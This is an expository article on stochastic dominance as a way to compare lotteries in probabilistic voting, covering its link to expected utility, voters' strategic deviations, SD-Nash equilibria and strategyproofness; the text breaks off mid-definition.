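# Stochastic dominance and voters' incentives when the outcome of a vote is a lottery

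## How can a ranking of options say which of two lotteries is better?

Most voting rules take in ballots and return one winner. A probabilistic voting rule, also called a social decision scheme, returns a lottery, which is a list of probabilities, one for each option, that add up to one. A random draw then picks the winner according to those probabilities. An option is an outcome the group can choose, such as a candidate or a proposal.

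Brandt (2017) observes in *Rolling the Dice* that most voting methods people think of as free of chance need a random draw when two options tie. Sometimes a lottery is the only fair way to choose. If one voter prefers *a*, another prefers *b* and nobody else votes, any rule that picks a single winner without using chance must favour one of the voters or one of the options.

Other rules use chance by design. The simplest is random ballot, which draws one ballot at random and elects the option ranked first on it, so each option's probability equals its share of first places. In an example from Brandt, three of five voters rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* third, and the other two rank *b* first, *c* second and *a* third. Random ballot gives *a* a probability of 3/5 and *b* a probability of 2/5. Another rule gives each option two points for every first place and one for every second place (the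 Borda count, for three options) and makes its probability proportional to its points. With the same ballots, it gives 6/15 to *a*, 7/15 to *b* and 2/15 to *c*.

Voters rank options on their ballots, but we need to know which of the two lotteries each voter would prefer. A preference extension is a rule that derives a ranking of lotteries from a ranking of options. It may leave some pairs of lotteries unranked when the ranking of options doesn't determine which is better. The extension that voting theorists use most is stochastic dominance (SD).

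### What a ranking leaves open

A voter who likes *a* better than *b* and *b* better than *c* has the ranking *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*. She would rather have *a* for certain than any gamble that might end in *b* or *c*. But her ranking doesn't determine whether she prefers *b* for certain or a coin flip between *a* and *c*. Two voters who submit this same ranking as their ballot can choose differently, because one who finds *b* nearly as good as *a* will take *b*, while one who finds *b* hardly better than *c* will flip the coin.

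The standard way to describe the difference between them is expected utility theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's choices among lotteries meet certain conditions of rationality, there are numbers $u(x)$ for the options, called utilities, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average

$$u(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,u(x).$$

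A utility function is consistent with a ranking if it gives higher-ranked options higher numbers. Adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no comparison between lotteries, so for the voter with *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* we can always set $u(a)=1$ and $u(c)=0$. Then $u(b)$ is the probability of *a* at which she would find a gamble between *a* and *c* exactly as good as having *b* for certain. Her ranking implies only that this number is between 0 and 1.

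### Adding up probability from the top

Stochastic dominance compares lotteries without using $u(b)$ at all. Start at the top of the voter's ranking and work down, and at each option ask how likely the lottery is to deliver that option or something she likes better. Lottery *p* dominates lottery *q* for her if *p* does at least as well as *q* at every step. In symbols, with $y \succsim x$ meaning that she ranks *y* at or above *x*, the condition is

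$$\sum_{y \succsim x} p(y) \;\ge\; \sum_{y \succsim x} q(y) \quad \text{for every option } x.$$

The dominance is strict if at least one of these inequalities is strict. Two lotteries are incomparable if neither dominates the other.

Three lotteries over *a*, *b* and *c* illustrate the possible results of a comparison. The last two columns give the running totals for a voter with *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*. The total for "*c* or better" is always 1, so it never affects the comparison.

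| Lottery | *a* | *b* | *c* | Chance of *a* | Chance of *b* or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| *q* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| *r* | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Lottery *p* strictly dominates *q* because both of its totals are higher. It also strictly dominates *r*, since their first totals are equal and *p* has the higher second total. Lotteries *q* and *r* are incomparable because *r* is more likely to deliver *a*, while *q* is more likely to deliver at least *b*.

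Comparing expected utilities leads to the same conclusions. With $u(a)=1$ and $u(c)=0$, lottery *p* is worth $0.5 + 0.3\,u(b)$ and *q* is worth $0.4 + 0.3\,u(b)$, so *p* is worth 0.1 more whatever $u(b)$ is. Lottery *r* is worth $0.5 + 0.1\,u(b)$, which is $0.1 - 0.2\,u(b)$ more than *q*. This difference is positive exactly when $u(b)$ is below 0.5. For example, a voter with $u(b)=0.2$ prefers *r*, by 0.52 to 0.46, while a voter with $u(b)=0.8$ prefers *q*, by 0.64 to 0.58.

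Two lotteries can be incomparable without being equally good. Each of these voters has a definite preference between *r* and *q*, but an observer who knows only the ranking cannot tell which lottery the voter prefers. Treating incomparable lotteries as ties would also lead to contradictions. The lottery that gives 0.6 to *a* and 0.4 to *c* is incomparable with both *p* and *q*, so it would tie with both, even though *p* is strictly better than *q*. *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions* (Aziz, Brandl and Brandt, 2015) separates the two kinds of uncertainty. A lottery describes the uncertainty about which option will win, and a set of plausible utility functions describes the uncertainty about what the voter wants.

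In the five-voter case above, SD determines which lottery each voter prefers, without any information about how much they like their second choice. For the three voters with *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*, the running totals are 0.6 and 1 under random ballot and 0.4 and about 0.87 under the points rule, so they prefer random ballot. For the other two, who rank *b* first, the totals are 0.4 and 0.4 under random ballot and about 0.47 and 0.6 under the points rule, so they prefer the points rule.

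### Why dominance and expected utility agree

The agreement in the example holds in general. Lottery *p* dominates lottery *q* for a voter if and only if *p* gives her at least as much expected utility as *q* under every utility function consistent with her ranking. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016) prove both directions in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, and the argument below follows their proof closely.

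Let the options, from best to worst, be $x_1 \succ x_2 \succ \dots \succ x_m$. Let $P_k$ be the probability that *p* delivers $x_k$ or better, and $Q_k$ the same for *q*. Dominance then means $P_k \ge Q_k$ for every *k*. For any utility function *u* consistent with the ranking, let $g_k = u(x_k) - u(x_{k+1})$ be the drop in utility from one option to the next. Each $g_k$ is positive because *u* assigns higher utility to better options.

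Now think of the options as rungs of a ladder, with $x_m$ at the bottom and $g_k$ as the distance between rung $x_{k+1}$ and rung $x_k$. The voter starts at the height of the worst option and gains the distance $g_k$ whenever the outcome is $x_k$ or better. This happens with probability $P_k$. So her expected utility is the height of the bottom rung plus each distance times the chance of climbing it:

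$$u(p) = u(x_m) + \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} g_k P_k .$$

The same formula holds for *q*, with $Q_k$ in place of $P_k$. Subtracting one from the other removes the bottom rung and leaves

$$u(p) - u(q) = \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \underbrace{\bigl(u(x_k)-u(x_{k+1})\bigr)}_{\text{utility gap}} \;\underbrace{\bigl(P_k - Q_k\bigr)}_{\text{difference in running totals}} .$$

We know from the ranking only that the utility gaps in this identity are positive, but we can compute the differences in running totals from the lotteries alone. If *p* dominates *q*, every term in the sum is a positive gap times a difference that is zero or more, so the sum cannot be negative. If the dominance is strict, at least one term is positive, so *p* gives the voter higher expected utility than *q* under every utility function consistent with the ranking.

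The other direction needs a utility function that exposes any failure of dominance. Suppose *p* does not dominate *q*. Then at some step *k* the running total of *q* is ahead, say by $\varepsilon = Q_k - P_k > 0$. Choose utilities that put nearly all the distance on the ladder at this one step: every option from $x_1$ to $x_k$ gets a number between $1-\varepsilon/3$ and 1, and every option below $x_k$ gets a number between 0 and $\varepsilon/3$, in the order of the ranking. Lottery *q* is then worth at least $(1-\varepsilon/3)\,Q_k$, which is no less than $Q_k - \varepsilon/3$. Lottery *p* is worth at most $P_k + \varepsilon/3$. The difference in favour of *q* is at least $\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon/3$, which is positive. So there is a consistent utility function under which *q* is better, and *p* fails the expected-utility test as well. (Brandl and colleagues use bands of width $\varepsilon/2$,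 for which these two bounds coincide; a third keeps them apart.)

For *r* and *q*, the difference in expected utility is $(1-u(b)) \times 0.1 + u(b) \times (-0.1)$, since *r* is 0.1 ahead on the first total and 0.1 behind on the second. If $u(b)=0.01$, almost all of the utility gap between *a* and *c* lies between *a* and *b*, and *r* has the higher expected utility by about 0.1. If $u(b)=0.99$, almost all of the gap lies between *b* and *c*, and *q* has the higher expected utility by about 0.1.

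One might also object to the concept because of these extreme utility functions. Dominance requires agreement among all consistent utility functions, including that of a voter who is almost indifferent between her first and second choices but finds the third dreadful. An observer with good reason to think that a voter's $u(b)$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9 could say confidently that she prefers *q* to *r*. SD is the right tool for an observer who knows only the ranking, but it makes no use of such additional information.

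### Moving probability up the ranking

Dominance can also be described without utilities. Lottery *p* dominates *q* exactly when one can turn *q* into *p* by moving probability only from options to others the voter ranks higher.

We can represent *q* as a box of 100 numbered tickets, from which one is drawn at random. Tickets 1 to 40 elect *a*, tickets 41 to 70 elect *b* and tickets 71 to 100 elect *c*. Changing tickets 41 to 50 from *b* to *a*, and tickets 71 to 80 from *c* to *b*, gives *p*. The voter does better under *p* if one of those twenty tickets is drawn and equally well otherwise, so it would be strange for her to prefer *q*.

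Turning *q* into *r* requires relabelling ten tickets from *b* to *a* and another ten from *b* to *c*. The voter gains on the first ten and loses on the second. Whether the voter prefers *r* depends on whether the gain from *b* to *a* is larger than the loss from *b* to *c*, which is why the threshold for $u(b)$ is 0.5. No other relabelling avoids a loss, because *r* puts more probability on *c* than *q* does, so some tickets must move down to *c*.

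In general, we can turn *q* into *p* by moving $P_{m-1} - Q_{m-1}$ from $x_m$ to $x_{m-1}$, then $P_{m-2} - Q_{m-2}$ from $x_{m-1}$ to $x_{m-2}$, and so on to the top. Dominance guarantees that none of these amounts is negative. Each option has enough probability to move, since it is left with exactly the probability that *p* gives it. Conversely, no upward move lowers a running total, so any series of such moves produces a lottery that dominates the original.

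Proofs about voting often use this picture for a single step. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) takes a lottery that gives some probability to an option *x* even though every voter prefers *y*. He moves all of *x*'s probability to *y* and notes that this raises every voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit their rankings.

The upward-move picture also shows that SD's appeal does not depend entirely on expected utility theory, since a person can violate that theory and still welcome any change that replaces worse outcomes with better ones. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) studies how to assign objects to people by lottery, and it allows preferences that violate expected utility theory as long as they respect stochastic dominance.

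### Two options, more than two, and ties

With two options, the only running total to compare is the probability of the better option. One of any two lotteries must give that option at least as high a probability as the other does, so SD is complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. Expected utility adds nothing here, because once the better option has utility 1 and the worse one has utility 0, there are no other utilities to determine. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) makes the same point in its own setting. With two options, the only possible expected-utility preferences are the three ordinal ones: a person prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent.

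With a third option, the ranking alone does not always determine which lottery is better. Brandl and colleagues give the example of *b* for certain against a lottery with 2/3 on *a* and 1/3 on *c*, where the better choice depends on whether $u(b)$ exceeds 2/3. The same construction works for any ranking with three or more levels, by comparing a middle option with a mixture of something better and something worse. Each further option adds another unknown utility and another running total that can favor the other lottery.

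If two lotteries *p* and *q* over *m* strictly ranked options are picked at random, with all lotteries equally likely, the chance that one dominates the other is exactly 2/*m*. SD therefore settles every pair when there are two options, two thirds of pairs when there are three, half when there are four and a fifth when there are ten. To prove the formula, represent each lottery by its $m-1$ running totals below 1, as points on a line from 0 to 1. All ways of interleaving the two sets of points are equally likely, and *p* dominates *q* when, reading from left to right, the points of *p* never outnumber those of *q*. By the ballot theorem, a classical result on counting votes, this is true of 1/*m* of the orders, and *q* dominates *p* equally often. These shares only indicate the scale of the problem, because voting rules do not produce lotteries in this random way, and the two lotteries that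 a single voter can choose between by changing her ballot are usually similar.

So far the rankings have had no ties. Many models allow a voter to be indifferent between options, and some applications require it. Brandt mentions assigning objects to people, where each person cares only about what she receives and is indifferent among all assignments that give her the same thing. The definition of SD already covers ties, because the options "at or above *x*" include those tied with *x*. In effect, the voter pools the probabilities of tied options. A consistent utility function must give tied options the same number, so the gap between their utilities is zero, and the equivalence theorem still holds.

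Ties make more lotteries comparable. Suppose the voter likes *a* best and is indifferent between *b* and *c*. Only the probability of *a* matters to her, so *p* and *r*, with 0.5 each, are equally good, and both are better than *q*. If she is instead indifferent between *a* and *b* and dislikes *c*, only the probability of *c* matters, and the order from best to worst is *p*, *q*, *r*. The two cases correspond to $u(b) = 0$ and $u(b) = 1$, and they rank *q* and *r* in opposite orders. In general, SD ranks every pair of lotteries when the voter sorts the options into at most two levels, and leaves some pairs unranked when there are three or more.

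### From statistics to voting

The idea is older than its use in voting. Fishburn (1989), in *Stochastic Dominance in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, traces the mathematics to Karamata in 1932 and Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in 1934. In statistics, Lehmann (1955), in *Ordered Families of Distributions*, compared several ways to make precise the intuition that a random quantity should tend to be larger when the parameter labelling its distribution is larger.

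Economists took up the idea for choices among risky amounts of money. Quirk and Saposnik (1962), in *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions*, connected it to the question of which gambles a person can rule out when her exact utility function is unknown. It became a central subject in economics with a cluster of papers from around 1969 to 1971. Fishburn's account of these papers begins with Hadar and Russell (1969), *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*.

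In the money version, outcomes are numbers and the running totals become a curve, the cumulative distribution function $F(x)$, which gives the probability of receiving *x* or less. One lottery dominates another if its curve lies nowhere above the other's. If the curves cross, the lotteries are incomparable. HET Website's *Riskiness* uses integration by parts to prove the equivalence with expected utility for this case. The ladder sum above is the same calculation for a finite list of options.

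Economists call this first-order dominance to distinguish it from second-order dominance, which requires agreement only among people who are averse to risk and therefore ranks more pairs of gambles. Second-order dominance has no direct counterpart for a ranking of candidates. Risk aversion, in the economists' sense, means that each additional dollar is worth less than the one before, so it depends on how far apart outcomes are in value. A ballot that lists *a*, *b* and *c* in order doesn't contain that information. First-order dominance is the version that carried over to voting because it needs only the order.

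Researchers began to study voting rules that return lotteries at about the same time as economists were developing stochastic dominance. Brandt credits the first formal studies to Zeckhauser in 1969, Fishburn in 1972 and Intriligator in 1973. In 1977, Gibbard required a sincere ballot to give the voter at least as much expected utility as any other ballot, on every utility scale that fits the voter's ranking. By the equivalence theorem, this means that the lottery from the sincere ballot must stochastically dominate the lottery from any other ballot. Bogomolnaia and Moulin popularized a weaker requirement based on the same comparison in their 2001 paper on assigning objects.

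### Why theorists who know only rankings favour it

The first reason to use rankings is that voters' utilities are hard to learn. Brandl and colleagues call it "quite unrealistic" to assume that anyone knows the voters' utility functions, and they add that voters themselves are often unsure how they would choose between lotteries. Brandt doubts that asking voters for their utilities would produce meaningful answers, because people who believe they can put numbers on options tend to choose those numbers arbitrarily. A complete preference over all lotteries may also be too complicated to write compactly on a ballot. Voters can report rankings with some confidence, so the theory should get as far as it can using only rankings.

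The second is that SD makes every comparison that a ranking alone can justify, and no others. If a planner knows only that a person maximises expected utility and has a certain ranking, the comparisons the planner can make with certainty are precisely those of stochastic dominance, as *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* states formally. An extension that compared more lotteries would have to assume something about how strongly the person prefers one option to another, and one that compared fewer would leave out comparisons on which every utility function consistent with the ranking agrees. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, explain the popularity of SD in this way. A guarantee stated in terms of dominance protects against manipulation whatever the voter's exact utilities are.

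Dominance also makes the comparison easier to compute, because it replaces a check over infinitely many consistent utility functions with $m-1$ inequalities between sums of probabilities, which a person can check by hand and a computer can check in bulk. Brandl and colleagues relied on this to prove that no voting rule could meet all the conditions they wanted it to satisfy at once. They wrote the conditions as linear inequalities and logical connectives and passed them to an automated solver.

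SD leaves some pairs of lotteries, such as *q* and *r*, incomparable, so a theorem about voters' behaviour has to add an assumption about voters who face such a pair. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025) stresses how much of the theory of randomised voting depends on how these pairs are treated. One theorist may require that the lottery from a sincere ballot never be incomparable with the lottery from a lie, since some utility function consistent with the voter's ranking would then favour the lie. Another may count a lie as tempting only if its lottery strictly dominates the sincere one, and a voting rule can pass this second test while failing the first.

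## When does stochastic dominance give a voter a reason to change her vote?

A voter deviates when she changes her ballot while everyone else's stays the same. Under a probabilistic voting rule, this replaces one lottery with another. If the new lottery strictly dominates the old one for her, her expected utility rises under any utilities consistent with her ranking, so an observer who knows only her ranking can tell that she gains.

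### With two options, any increase counts

With two options, stochastic dominance ranks lotteries by the probability of the option the voter prefers. She therefore has a reason to change her vote if and only if some other ballot raises that probability, however slightly.

Under random ballot, a voter in a committee of five who prefers *a* but has named *b* can add 1/5 to the probability of *a* by switching. In an electorate of 1,001, she can add about 0.001. Both switches are strict improvements under stochastic dominance. Kirneva and Nuñez's *Designing binary social decisions* uses such small increases in a mechanism for majority decisions. In that mechanism, unanimous votes for the minority's option are unstable because a single voter can give the majority's option a positive probability.

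The conclusion that she will switch assumes that switching takes no effort. SD gives the sign of her gain in expected utility but not its size. The gain is the increase in probability times the utility gap between the two options, and in a large electorate it can be too small to justify the trouble of finding out which ballot helps.

### With three options, the favourite's chance is not enough

For a voter who ranks *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*, the chance of *b* or better is one minus the chance of *c*. A deviation therefore strictly dominates exactly when the chance of *a* does not fall, the chance of *c* does not rise, and at least one of the two changes. (With four or more options, the totals in between can also fail. Moving from probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 helps the favourite and hurts the worst option, but the chance of getting one of the top two falls from 0.7 to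 0.4.)

A voter's ranking of the options may not determine whether she should change her vote, even when the change would raise her favourite's chance of winning. Heo and Manjunath (2017), in *Implementation in stochastic dominance Nash equilibria*, give an example with three voters and plurality voting. The option with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties. Voter 1 ranks *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*, voter 2 ranks *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a* and voter 3 ranks *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *b*. Suppose voters 1 and 2 vote for *b* and voter 3 votes for *c*, so that *b* wins for certain. If voter 1 switches to *a*, each option has one vote and wins with probability 1/3. The chance of her favourite winning rises from 0 to 1/3, but so does the chance of her worst option winning, so neither lottery stochastically dominates the other for her.

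With $u(a)=1$ and $u(c)=0$, her expected utility is $(1+u(b))/3$ from the three-way tie and $u(b)$ from the certain win of *b*. She gains from switching if $u(b)$ is below 1/2 and loses if it is above. Brandt and Lederer (2024) use the same two lotteries as their example of an incomparable pair in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*.

### A dominating deviation that does nothing for the favourite

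A deviation can also strictly dominate without raising the favourite's chance of winning. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) gives an example under instant-runoff voting. In the paper's version, voters rank as many options as they like, and each ballot counts for its highest-ranked option still in the race. The option with the fewest ballots drops out, with ties broken at random, and the count repeats until one option remains. A ballot has no further effect once all the options on it have dropped out.

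There are three options and six voters. Voter 1's true ranking is A, B, C. The other five ballots are:

- voter 2: A, then B
- voter 3: A only
- voter 4: B, then C
- voter 5: C, then A
- voter 6: C only

If voter 1 votes sincerely, A starts with three ballots, C with two and B with one. B drops out and voter 4's ballot moves to C, which leaves A and C with three each. The random draw then eliminates one of them, so A and C each win with probability 1/2.

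If voter 1 instead submits B, A, C, each option starts with two ballots, and the random draw eliminates each option with probability 1/3.

| First to drop out | Ballots in the next count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 3, C 2 | B wins |
| B | A 3, C 3 | A or C wins, with probability 1/2 each |
| C | A 3, B 2 | A wins |

If A drops out, voter 2's ballot moves to B, while voter 3 has listed nobody else. If B drops out, voter 1's ballot moves to A and voter 4's to C. If C drops out, voter 5's ballot moves to A, and voter 6's has no further effect.

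So A wins with probability 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/2, B with probability 1/3, and C with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. For voter 1, the probability that A wins stays at 1/2, while the probability that A or B wins rises from 1/2 to 5/6. The insincere ballot therefore strictly dominates the sincere one, and it raises her expected utility by $u(B)/3$ on the scale where A is worth 1 and C is worth 0.

Her favourite, A, has the same chance of winning as before because two changes cancel out. In the third of cases where A drops out first, it loses its even chance of winning. In the third where C drops out first, A's even chance becomes a certain win. C loses its even chance in both of these cases, so its overall chance of winning falls by 1/3, and B's rises by the same amount.

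If voter 1 lists only B, or B then C, each option wins with probability 1/3. If she puts C first or leaves the ballot blank, C wins for certain. Any ballot with A first has the same effect as her sincere one. The ballot B, A, C dominates all of these, so it is her best reply for every value of $u(B)$.

The example depends on an exact three-way tie, which would be rare in a large electorate, but it is enough to show, as Heitzig and Simmons intend, that instant-runoff ballots do not reliably reveal voters' favourites. They give a similar example for a rule that elects the option with the smallest maximum opposition. An option's maximum opposition is the largest number of voters who rank any one rival above it. Voter 1 again ranks A, B, C, a second voter ranks B and C equal above A, and a third ranks C, A, B. Sincere voting elects C for certain. If voter 1 puts B above A, the result is a coin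 toss between B and C. Her favourite, A, has no chance either way, but she prefers the coin toss under any utilities that fit her ranking.

### Moving probability only to the favourite

Checking every running total is tedious, so most equilibrium proofs use a simple sufficient condition instead. Let *t* be the voter's unique favourite, *q* the current lottery and *p* the lottery after she deviates. If the deviation makes at least one option other than *t* less likely and none of them more likely, then *p* strictly dominates *q* for her.

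This is a special case of moving probability up the ranking, because whatever the other options lose must go to *t*, which she ranks above all of them. Her gain in expected utility is

$$u(p)-u(q)=\sum_{x\neq t}\bigl(q(x)-p(x)\bigr)\bigl(u(t)-u(x)\bigr),$$

where every first factor is zero or more, at least one is positive, and every second factor is positive.

The argument depends only on which option is the voter's favourite, so a theorem built on it can leave most of the voters' rankings unspecified. Under random ballot, for example, a voter who has named some *y* other than her favourite can switch to her favourite and move probability of exactly $1/n$ from *y* to *t*, where *n* is the number of voters. A deviation that only moves probability away from the voter's worst option also strictly dominates. Voter 1's instant-runoff ballot is an example, since C's probability falls by 1/3 and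 no other option's probability falls.

Some proofs need slightly more than SD. *Pareto Efficient Nash Implementation Via Approval Voting* (2015) assumes expected utility throughout, but its first theorem uses only two facts about voters. When the outcome is a uniform draw from a list of options, a voter gains by adding an option she prefers to the current draw, and she gains by removing an option she likes less than the current draw. Both facts follow from the assumption that shifting probability from something worse to something better is an improvement. However, a voter's ranking often doesn't determine whether she prefers an option to a draw from a list. Under SD, adding an option is guaranteed to help only if she ranks it above everything already on the list. Her favourite always meets this condition, but for an option in the middle, we have to assume that she has a definite preference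 between it and the draw.

### Which changes of a plurality vote help?

Meir (2016) characterises every deviation that strictly dominates under plurality with random tie-breaking, in *Random Tie-breaking with Stochastic Dominance*. A single voter can change the set of tied winners in only a few ways, and his result gives a short test for each.

| Effect of the deviation on the winners | It strictly dominates when |
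|---|---|
| One option takes another's place | she ranks the new option higher than the one it replaces |
| One option joins the winners | she ranks it above all the current winners |
| One option leaves a tie | she ranks it below all the winners that remain |
| A tie becomes a win for one option | she ranks that option above the others in the tie |
| A sole winner becomes part of a tie | she ranks all the others in the tie above it |

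The fourth test covers voting for the lesser evil. Suppose *b* and *c* are tied and *a* is far behind. A voter with *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* who votes for *a* gets a coin toss between *b* and *c*, but she can get *b* for certain by switching her vote to *b*. She has a reason to switch as long as she ranks *b* above *c*, regardless of how much she likes *b*.

A change of vote can fail the second test even if it makes the voter's worst option less likely. If *a* and *c* are tied and her vote could bring *b* into the tie, she would go from even chances of *a* and *c* to equal chances of all three. That lowers the chance of her worst option, *c*, from 1/2 to 1/3, but lowers the chance of her favourite, *a*, by the same amount. The two lotteries are therefore incomparable, and her expected utility rises only if $u(b)$ is above 1/2.

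### Two versions of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her strategy alone. When voters' preferences over lotteries are incomplete, there are two natural criteria for what counts as a gain. Let $f(v)$ be the lottery that results from the ballots $v$, and let $f(v_i', v_{-i})$ be the lottery that results if voter *i* alone changes her ballot to $v_i'$.

- The ballots form an **SD-Nash equilibrium** if, for every voter *i* and every ballot $v_i'$, the lottery $f(v)$ dominates $f(v_i', v_{-i})$ for voter *i*.
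- They form a **weak SD-Nash equilibrium** if, for every voter *i* and every ballot $v_i'$, the lottery $f(v_i', v_{-i})$ does not strictly dominate $f(v)$ for voter *i*.

Heo and Manjunath call the first version strong. By the equivalence between dominance and expected utility, a profile is an SD-Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for every combination of utility functions consistent with the voters' rankings. If a profile is a Nash equilibrium for at least one such combination, it is a weak SD-Nash equilibrium. With two options, the two versions coincide because SD ranks all lotteries.

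The three-voter plurality example shows that they differ. In the table, each voter's utility is 1 for her first choice, *s* for her second and 0 for her last.

| Votes of voters 1, 2, 3 | Result | Deviations that matter | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b*, *b*, *b* | *b* wins | none changes the result | SD-Nash |
| *a*, *b*, *a* | *a* wins | voter 3 can force a three-way tie | weak; Nash if her *s* is at least 1/2 |
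| *b*, *b*, *c* | *b* wins | voter 1 can force a three-way tie | weak; Nash if her *s* is at most 1 and at least 1/2 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | three-way tie | each voter can elect her second choice | weak; Nash if every *s* is at most 1/2 |

Heo and Manjunath choose utilities equivalent to *s* = 0.01 for voters 1 and 2 and *s* = 0.99 for voter 3. The votes *a*, *b*, *a* are then a Nash equilibrium, because voter 3 likes *a* almost as much as her favourite. The votes *b*, *b*, *c* are not an equilibrium, because voter 1 cares almost exclusively about *a* and would switch to *a* for a one-in-three chance of it. Sincere voting, in the last row, is not one either, because voter 3 would rather vote for *a* and make it certain to win.

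A profile can pass the weak test even though some voter would deviate whatever her utilities are. Suppose a voter with *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*, whose utilities are scaled so that $u(a) = 1$ and $u(c) = 0$, currently gets the three alternatives with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. One other ballot would give her 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, which is better if $u(b)$ is below 1/2. Another would give her 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2, which is better if $u(b)$ is above 1/3. Neither lottery dominates the current one, but she prefers at least one of them to it whatever the value of $u(b)$.

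The gap closes if she may also choose her ballot at random. Tossing a coin between the two alternatives gives her 0.425, 0.275 and 0.3, which strictly dominates what she has now. In *Stochastic dominance equilibria in two-person noncooperative games*, Perea ý Monsuwé, Peters and colleagues (2005) let players randomise and count a strategy as a best reply if it leads to a lottery that no other available lottery strictly dominates. They characterise the resulting equilibria using utility functions that represent the players' rankings, and prove that such equilibria exist. Work on games of this kind goes back at least to *Non-cooperative stochastic dominance games* (1978).

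Ekici and Kesten (2016) study the probabilistic serial mechanism, a rule that assigns objects to people by lottery. They report that truthful reports always form an "ordinal Nash equilibrium" under this rule but may not form a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium in the strong sense is a Nash equilibrium for every consistent utility function, so their result concerns the weak version. It therefore supports weaker predictions about how people will behave than the name suggests.

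### Refuting an equilibrium is easier than proving one

A profile is not an equilibrium if any voter has a strictly dominating deviation. That voter gains under every consistent utility function, so whatever the other voters' preferences are, the profile fails both versions of SD-Nash equilibrium and is not an ordinary Nash equilibrium for any consistent utilities. In the instant-runoff example, voter 1's ballot B, A, C rules out the sincere profile as an equilibrium, even though several of the other voters have revealed only part of their rankings.

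Proving that a profile is an SD-Nash equilibrium requires checking every deviation by every voter. With three options, a voter in the instant-runoff example can fill in her ballot in 16 ways, counting partial rankings and a blank ballot. Each of the six voters can therefore switch to 15 other ballots, which gives 90 deviations with two inequalities to check for each. If any of these 180 inequalities fails, some utility function consistent with that voter's ranking gives her a reason to deviate. In practice, researchers avoid the enumeration by finding a property of the rule that covers all deviations at once.

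Incomparable deviations fall between the two cases. An incomparable deviation means that the profile is not stable for all consistent utilities, but it does not establish that the voter will deviate. In the plurality example, the votes *a*, *b*, *c* and *a*, *b*, *a* differ only in voter 3's ballot, and the lotteries they produce are incomparable for her. Her ability to switch between them disqualifies both profiles under the strong definition and neither under the weak one. An actual voter 3 would switch her vote in exactly one of the two profiles, unless she was indifferent between the lotteries.

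The asymmetry matters most in implementation, where the aim is to design a game whose equilibria all give the intended outcome. The designer has to prove that some profile giving that outcome is an equilibrium and that no profile giving a different outcome is. The second task covers many more profiles, but each needs only one dominating deviation, and a well-designed game can provide it in the same way every time.

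Heo and Manjunath's general construction does this with an integer game. Each voter submits, among other things, two lotteries and a whole number. If at least three voters' submissions all differ from one another, the voter with the highest number *k* determines the result, which gives weight $k/(k+1)$ to one of her lotteries and $1/(k+1)$ to the other. She can give the larger weight to her favourite and announce a higher number, which leaves less probability for everything else. Since there is no largest whole number, someone can always improve her result, so none of these profiles is an equilibrium. Kirneva and Nuñez object that integer games are hard to use in practice, which is one reason they look for voting procedures that achieve the same result with ordinary ballots.

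### Voters who cannot change the lottery

Every lottery dominates itself, though not strictly, so a voter who cannot change the lottery has no reason to deviate, and her vote meets even the strong definition of equilibrium. If no voter can change the lottery alone, the profile is an SD-Nash equilibrium whatever the voters' preferences are.

This is why the votes *b*, *b*, *b* pass the strong test in the plurality example, although *b* is voter 3's last choice. They would pass even if *b* were everyone's last choice. Kirneva and Nuñez identify the same problem in majority voting between two options, where any sufficiently lopsided vote is an equilibrium. The margin need not be large. If voters may abstain and only two members of the minority vote, those two decide the outcome. A single member of the majority who turned out would still lose by two votes to one, so she has no reason to turn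 out.

One response is to exclude weakly dominated ballots, those for which some other ballot is never worse for the voter and is sometimes better. In a majority vote between two options, this eliminates votes for the option the voter likes less. Kirneva and Nuñez accept the approach as sound but note that it also eliminates abstention, so it cannot describe elections in which some people don't vote.

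With three options, excluding weakly dominated ballots does not always rule out equilibria in which everyone prefers another option to the winner. Suppose seven voters all rank *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* and all vote for *b* under plurality. No voter can change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium, and *b* wins although everyone prefers *a*. A vote for *b* is not weakly dominated, because it is the best ballot when the other six votes split evenly between *b* and *c*.

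Another response is to choose a rule under which every ballot affects the lottery. If the same seven voters use random ballot, any of them can move 1/7 of the probability from *b* to *a* by naming her favourite, and the resulting lottery strictly dominates the original one, whatever the other six do. Unanimous votes for *b* are then no longer an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium has all seven voters naming *a*. The drawback is that when voters disagree, an option that only one of the seven supports wins with probability 1/7, even if the other six rank it last.

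## Which voting rules make a sincere ballot best whatever the others do?

Under random ballot, a voter never needs to guess how the others will vote, because naming her favourite is best for her in every case. SD-strategyproofness is the general form of this property. Let $R$ be the list of all the voters' ballots, $f(R)$ the lottery that the rule $f$ returns, and $f(R_i', R_{-i})$ the lottery it returns when voter *i* alone submits $R_i'$ in place of her true ranking $R_i$. The rule is SD-strategyproof if

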